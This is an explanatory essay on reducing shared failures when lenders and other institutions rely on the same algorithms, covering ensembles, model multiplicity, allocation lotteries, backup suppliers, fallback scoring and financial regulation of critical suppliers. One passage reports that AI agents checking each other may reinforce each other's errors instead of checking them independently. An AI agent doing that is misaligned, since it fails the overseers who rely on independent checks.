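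Researchers have measured recovery more fully in artificial settings. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested how programs that learn by trial and error cope with changes in a simple grid world. It reported the immediate damage from each change separately, then combined performance before and after the change, final performance, recovery time and the amount regained into one score. No method did best under every kind of change. These programs learn the result of each action immediately, so their recovery times are a poor guide to how quickly a lender could recover.

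*Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* found very few studies of real resilience curves, even for physical infrastructure, because most researchers had used simulations or hypothetical drawings. A comparable study of lending would have to follow a working lender from the closure until its decisions had recovered, and find out what happened to the people it rejected.

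### What a resilience score leaves out

A lender can be resilient in one function but not in another. If it stops lending as soon as a town's mill closes, its profits may recover within three months while the town's shops go without credit for two years. Kovalenko and Sornette therefore insist on specifying a system's goals before trying to make it resilient. They add that the depth of a fall and the speed of recovery depend on the shock's severity and duration, so even one function has no single resilience figure.

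One curve is also weak evidence of general ability. A lender may recover quickly because the mill reopens or the government steps in. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that curves from several events reveal more about a system's capacity to cope than the outcome of a single event. A lender that has been through only one closure would have to get most of those curves from simulations or drills.

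High resilience isn't always desirable. A moneylender who charges ruinous rates may survive every recession and police raid. A hiring system that wrongly rejects anyone with a tremor may recover from an outage within minutes and resume rejecting them. The resilience curve would show an excellent recovery in both cases, because it measures recovery against performance before the shock.

Robustness benchmarks test how a model performs on altered data, but not how the institution using it responds. Lenders A and B would get the same benchmark score for the mill's closure because both models fall to 70 per cent, even though A takes three times as long to recover. To measure that difference in advance, someone would have to add realistic test applications to each lender's ordinary work without telling the staff, then time how long it took anyone to notice the wrong decisions.

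## Ways to keep redundancy and diversity, and their costs

A lender might test its decision system and find that wrong decisions go unnoticed for months. It could respond by averaging several models, deciding close cases by lottery, paying for a second supplier, or keeping its loan officers in practice at judging applications. These remedies protect against different failures, so a lender can spend heavily on one and still misjudge most applicants from a town after the local mill closes.

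### Averaging several models

Suppose two models predict how many months a laid-off mill worker will take to find a job. One predicts 8 and the other 14, and the right answer is 10. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, an average of 10. The average of the two predictions is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The difference between the average squared error and the squared error of the average prediction is 9. This equals the spread, the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average. Each prediction is 3 months from 11, and 3² = 9.

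Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that this always holds when an ensemble averages its members' predictions:

ensemble's squared error = members' average squared error − spread

To prove it, let y be the right answer, fᵢ the prediction of member i, and f̄ the average prediction.

1. Split each member's error into two parts: fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).
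2. Square both sides: (fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)².
3. Average over all the members. The middle term disappears because the distances fᵢ − f̄ add up to zero, so the members' average error equals the spread plus the ensemble's error.

An averaged ensemble's squared error is therefore never higher than the average of its members' squared errors, but it can be higher than the best member's. If the true value were 10 and two models predicted 11 and 15, the ensemble would predict 13, with a squared error of 9, while the better model's would be 1. If the members are identical, the spread is zero and averaging does not reduce the error.

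A lender can measure the spread of the models' predictions before knowing whether an applicant will repay. Because the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, the models' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread. If the models disagree strongly about an applicant, some of them must be wrong about her, and the lender can refer her case to a loan officer. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the models are right, because models that all count mill wages as safe income will agree about mill workers whether or not those wages are safe.

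Developers can also train the members to disagree. Negative correlation learning does this by rewarding each member for moving away from the ensemble's average, and *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* connects it to Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. The method suits a lender that always uses the average. It could be harmful if ten lenders each took one member, because predictions of 0 and 20 months average to the correct 10, but neither is useful alone.

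An ensemble that every lender uses is still one shared system. Suppose three models each misjudge 10 per cent of applicants, independently of one another. If three lenders each use a different model, all three misjudge the same applicant 0.1 per cent of the time. If they all follow the models' majority vote, each lender's error rate falls to 2.8 per cent, but they all misjudge the same people, so 28 times as many applicants have no lender that judges them correctly. Hedden and Raghavan's shared ensemble, which hired the best people in their simulation, has the same drawback.

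### Equally accurate models that disagree

Decision-makers can often use different models with little loss of accuracy, because many models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and they call the models that perform close to the best the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. If the wage and savings models in the mill town are two such models, a lender whose rivals all use wages could switch to savings without making more mistakes in ordinary years.

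*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and traces the differences between models to developers' choices. Developers who follow convention, for example by adopting a popular model without checking that it suits the task, tend to end up with similar systems. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training, produce more variety. But developers learn their effect only after training the model, and training many large models is expensive.

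The variety available may also be less useful than it looks. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants, all equally good if the aim is to pick qualified people. But the models in a Rashomon set may produce only a small, unrepresentative selection of these choices. In a case study of healthcare places, Jain and colleagues tried several ways of finding equally good models, and the same people tended to miss out each time.

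They give two main reasons for this beyond the difficulty of finding the models. Institutions usually take the people with the best scores, so small differences between applicants decide who is selected. The data may also lead every accurate model to rate some qualified people as risky, as it might a market trader with irregular income.

### Training several models on one dataset

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. Many training methods use random numbers, so running one again on the same data produces a different model.

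Whether this helps depends on the source of the errors. Suppose a training method misjudges a particular trader 10 per cent of the time, averaged over all the datasets and random numbers it might have used. At one extreme, the random numbers cause all the errors, so one run in ten misjudges her whatever the dataset, and three runs all misjudge her only 0.1 per cent of the time. At the other extreme, the dataset causes all the errors, so one dataset in ten makes every run misjudge her, and three runs on the same dataset all misjudge her 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single run does.

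Cohen and colleagues proved a result for methods close to the favourable extreme. They call a method ρ-pointwise replicable if, when the random numbers stay the same, two datasets drawn separately from the same source give the same prediction about any given person with probability at least 1 − ρ. Let q be the chance that a single run misjudges the person, and suppose it is below one half. Then, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets, the chance that k runs all misjudge her is at most

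(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

The limit shrinks exponentially with k as long as the quantity in brackets is below 1. If q is 5 per cent and ρ is 1 per cent, the limit is 4 per cent for two runs, 0.8 per cent for three and about 0.03 per cent for five. A method whose results barely depend on the data can still produce varied models, because if the data do not determine the answer, the random numbers must, and the developer can draw new ones for every run.

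The guarantee is weaker than it appears from these numbers. With ρ at 1 per cent, it excludes up to 10 per cent of datasets, and every run might fail on those. That is more than the 5 per cent error rate of a single run. A much smaller ρ would solve this, but the data needed grows roughly as the square of 1/ρ, or faster. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that training each model on its own data usually takes fewer resources.

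Rerunning a method also can't make up for a group missing from the data. If traders are a share p of all borrowers, the chance that n randomly chosen records include no traders is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one borrower in a thousand is a trader, 1,000 records will include no traders about 37 per cent of the time, and 5,000 records about 0.7 per cent of the time. Each extra 2,300 records or so makes this ten times less likely. When traders are missing from the data, every model may reject them, however many models the developer trains. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no learning method can avoid the need for extra data. A lender that rejects all traders can't get that data from its own loans because of the selective-labels problem.

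A developer with limited data can split it in half and train one model on each half. Each model learns from fewer records and may be less accurate, but an unlucky sample in one half does not affect the model trained on the other. If the models could learn a rule that is always right, the theoretical upper limit on how often both fail together is lower than the limit on how often a single model trained on all the data fails. This guarantee does not hold if no such rule exists, because both models may lack the same information.

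Krogh and Vedelsby trained an ensemble of five small neural networks using 200 examples. Withholding a different 40 examples from each network left the ensemble about as accurate as training every network on all 200. In other experiments, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, so a developer would have to test it on each task.

### Lotteries for close decisions

Institutions can also keep the same model but randomise decisions. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that fairness often requires this when there are too few jobs, treatments or places for everyone who deserves one. The paper draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that a person has a claim to a good if she is owed it for reasons of fairness. If two patients have almost equal claims to one kidney, automatically giving it to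 the one with the slightly stronger claim ignores the other's claim completely. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives both patients a chance.

Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objected that a weighted lottery could produce a very unfair result. Jain and colleagues give the example of two patients, one with a 99 per cent chance of survival and the other with a 1 per cent chance. If the second patient won the lottery, the first would have good reason to complain. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and draws lots only among people near the cutoff.

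Suppose three employers use the same score to rank 1,000 applicants, and each interviews 250. Without a lottery, the same 250 people get all the interviews and 750 get none. Now suppose each employer invites the top 125 and draws its other 125 at random from the next 250 people on the list. Each person in the draw has a 50 per cent chance of an interview with each employer, and a 12.5 per cent chance of getting none. The number of people without an interview falls from 750 to about 656. This only works if the employers hold separate draws, because a shared draw would give all three the same 125 people and leave the number at 750.

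Jain and colleagues tested lotteries on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people. The task was to give help to the quarter most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year, which 44 per cent of them did. In one version, the researchers trained 11 models on random halves of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 would have chosen got a place, and the rest of the places went to a lottery among people whom only some of the models would have chosen. The table shows the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed for a year:

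| Type of model | Share of places decided by lottery | No lottery | Lottery where models disagree | Lottery of the same size near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

Deciding a third of the places by lottery lost only 0.2 percentage points, partly because the models were not very accurate, so their rankings of similar people contained little information. The loss would be larger where predictions were better. In simulations with made-up claims and at least three decision-makers, a 2 per cent loss of expected benefit could reduce the share of people rejected by everyone by more than 20 per cent.

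The main objection to a lottery is that two applicants with identical records may get different answers, and any reason the institution gives the loser would also apply to the winner. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a similar complaint about choosing among equally good models, that the decisions are hard to justify and individuals bear the consequences. It adds that researchers have hardly tested whether differences between models still affect decisions when people make the final ones.

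The objection is weak when two equal candidates compete for one place, because no procedure can give it to both, but it is much stronger when nothing is scarce. A hospital should not draw lots over whether to report a tumour, and a lender with plenty of money has no reason to refuse one of two equally reliable borrowers. Jain and colleagues also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant separately.

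A badly designed lottery can still make selection depend on tiny differences in score. Many research funders accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots for the rest, partly to save their panels from debating such differences. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) shows that this three-tier design is unstable. In the interview example, the applicant ranked 375th has a fair chance and the one ranked 376th has none. The paper proposes a lottery in which the chance of selection changes smoothly with the score.

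Lotteries near the cutoff also don't help a trader whose shared score is far below it. Jain and colleagues tried a separate lottery for people unlike most in the training data. It covered about a fifth of the people but only 1 to 3 per cent of the places, and lowered the share of well-chosen places by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That loss is modest, but very few of the unusual people benefited.

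### A second supplier that really differs

A lender with a contract for a second model can keep working when its main supplier has an outage. The second model protects against misjudgements only if it gets different applicants wrong, and choosing a different brand does not guarantee that. The lender can check by testing both models for response diversity before it signs the contract. Tieman and Markou's compression measure might help it draw up a shortlist. The measure's link with shared errors was strongest on two very difficult tests, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA-Diamond.

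The same problem occurs inside organisations that use one AI agent to check another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models may share weaknesses, a failure they call "monoculture collapse". They also describe agents that reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently.

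The value of a standby supplier depends on how often it fails at the same time as the main one. Suppose a lender expects its main supplier to have one long outage every 20 years, costing the lender 2 million. A standby that always worked would be worth up to 100,000 a year. If half the outages also stopped the standby, perhaps because both suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company, it would be worth at most 50,000 a year. That amount has to cover the standby supplier's fee and the cost of connecting its system and testing it after every update.

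### Loans reserved for learning

Neither supplier can tell a lender much about people it never lends to. The lender can find out by reserving a fixed number of loans for applicants it would normally reject. If it made ten such loans a month to traders and about 60 per cent of them repaid, after a year it would know their repayment rate to within about 9 percentage points. If each loan is for 5,000 and the lender loses half of it in a default, the 48 expected defaults among the 120 loans would cost 120,000, less the interest from the traders who repay.

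If the lender spread the 120 loans over ten neglected groups, it would know each group's repayment rate only to within about 28 percentage points. It might learn more from the same number of loans by choosing rejected applicants about whom its models disagree. In another of Krogh and Vedelsby's experiments, an ensemble of networks learned faster when each new example was the one, out of 800 candidates, on which the networks disagreed most. The lender should still choose some applicants at random, because its models may all be wrong about the same group.

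### A simple fallback and practice without the model

A fallback model can be much simpler than the main one, such as a points table that uses five facts about a borrower. If the table runs on the lender's own computers, it still works during an outside supplier's outage. Suppose the main model misjudges 5 per cent of 1,000 weekly applications and the table misjudges 9 per cent. In a two-week outage, the table would make 80 more mistakes than the main model. Without the table, two loan officers could decide only 100 of the 2,000 applications, and the other 1,900 applicants would have to wait.

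The facts the table uses determine which failures it covers. A table based on wages would help in an outage but would misjudge the mill workers just as the main model does. A table based on savings and past payments might help in both cases. Littlewood and Miller's result implies that it could be the better backup even if it made more mistakes in an ordinary year.

If the lender runs the table alongside the main model every day, a sudden rise in disagreements between them can warn it of trouble before any loans go bad. Some of these warnings will be false. The lender also has to decide in advance how much disagreement is enough to act on, and who has the authority to switch off the main model. Otherwise a manager may spend weeks explaining the warnings away.

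Drills test whether staff can take over from the model, so a lender with too few officers can find this out on a quiet day rather than in a real outage. A form of practice that takes less time is for each officer to decide five applications a week before seeing the model's recommendation. This takes a fifth of her time. It also lets the lender measure how often she and the model make different mistakes, which it couldn't do if she saw the recommendation first.

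The case for drills depends partly on how quickly people lose unused skills, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on that. But drills also reveal missing passwords, outdated instructions and staff shortages, and finding these problems would justify an occasional drill even if skills never faded.

### Rules for critical suppliers

A single lender can do little about a cloud company that every bank depends on, so financial regulators have begun to supervise such companies directly. The European Union does this under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that EU supervisors named 19 critical suppliers of information and communications technology on 18 November 2025. These include cloud, data centre and network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical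 ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the supervisors began by collecting the registers that financial firms must keep of their technology contracts. Supervisors can use those registers to see which firms share a supplier.

Supervision was due to start in 2026. The suppliers face yearly risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The European authorities planned for about 30 supervisors, fewer than two per supplier, although staff from national authorities join the inspection teams.

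Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The four companies on the Treasury's first list are the relevant British or European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England and two other regulators began overseeing them on 13 July 2026, the date set in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The regulators look only at the resilience of the services these companies provide to British finance.

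The list contains no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee had recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury could still add AI companies, because the law sets no limit on the number of designations, as *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* confirms.

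These rules may make a shared supplier fail less often, but they don't provide a second supplier. In the beta-factor model, they reduce the rate of common-cause failures. They also focus on interruptions of service, so a cloud company could pass every inspection while running a credit score that misjudges every mill worker in the country.

Supervision could increase banks' dependence on a supplier if they took its designation as approval. The FCA warns that designation is not the same as authorisation, and firms under both regimes remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. A bank that relaxed its contingency planning because a regulator was watching its supplier would be making the mistake Sagan described, in which guards become less careful because they expect other guards to catch problems.

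### The case for one well-tested system

Every additional system needs security, audits and updates. If each system that holds customers' records has a 2 per cent chance of a break-in each year, five systems have a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one break-in. A hospital with time to check 10,000 scans can test one model on all of them or ten models on 1,000 each, and rare faults are easier to miss in the smaller tests.

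Faults can also take longer to find when the work is divided between models. The small lender that waits four months for enough loans to detect a rise in defaults would wait eight months if it split its loans between two models and judged each only on its own loans. It can avoid some of this delay by having both models score every application.

Inconsistency between models also harms applicants. Ganesh and colleagues note that advice based on one model often fails with another. A borrower may spend a year paying off a credit card because the debt counted against her under one model, then be rejected under the next for a different reason.

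The most direct drawback is lower accuracy, and how much is lost depends on how the lender uses its second model. Suppose the lender gets 1,000 applications a month. Its wage model misjudges 5 per cent of them in ordinary times and 30 per cent in the year after the mill closes, while a savings model misjudges 7 per cent in ordinary times and 10 per cent after a closure. If the lender always sends half of its applications to the savings model, it makes 120 more mistakes in an ordinary year but 1,200 fewer in the year after a closure. The split reduces mistakes overall only if closures happen more than about once every eleven years.

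The lender could instead keep the savings model on standby and switch every application to it once somebody notices the problem. This loses no accuracy in ordinary years. In the year after the closure, it avoids 2,000 mistakes if the lender switches after two months, and only 400 if the lender takes ten months. The standby avoids more mistakes than the permanent split if the lender switches within six months, but the split protects half of the applicants even if nobody notices the problem.
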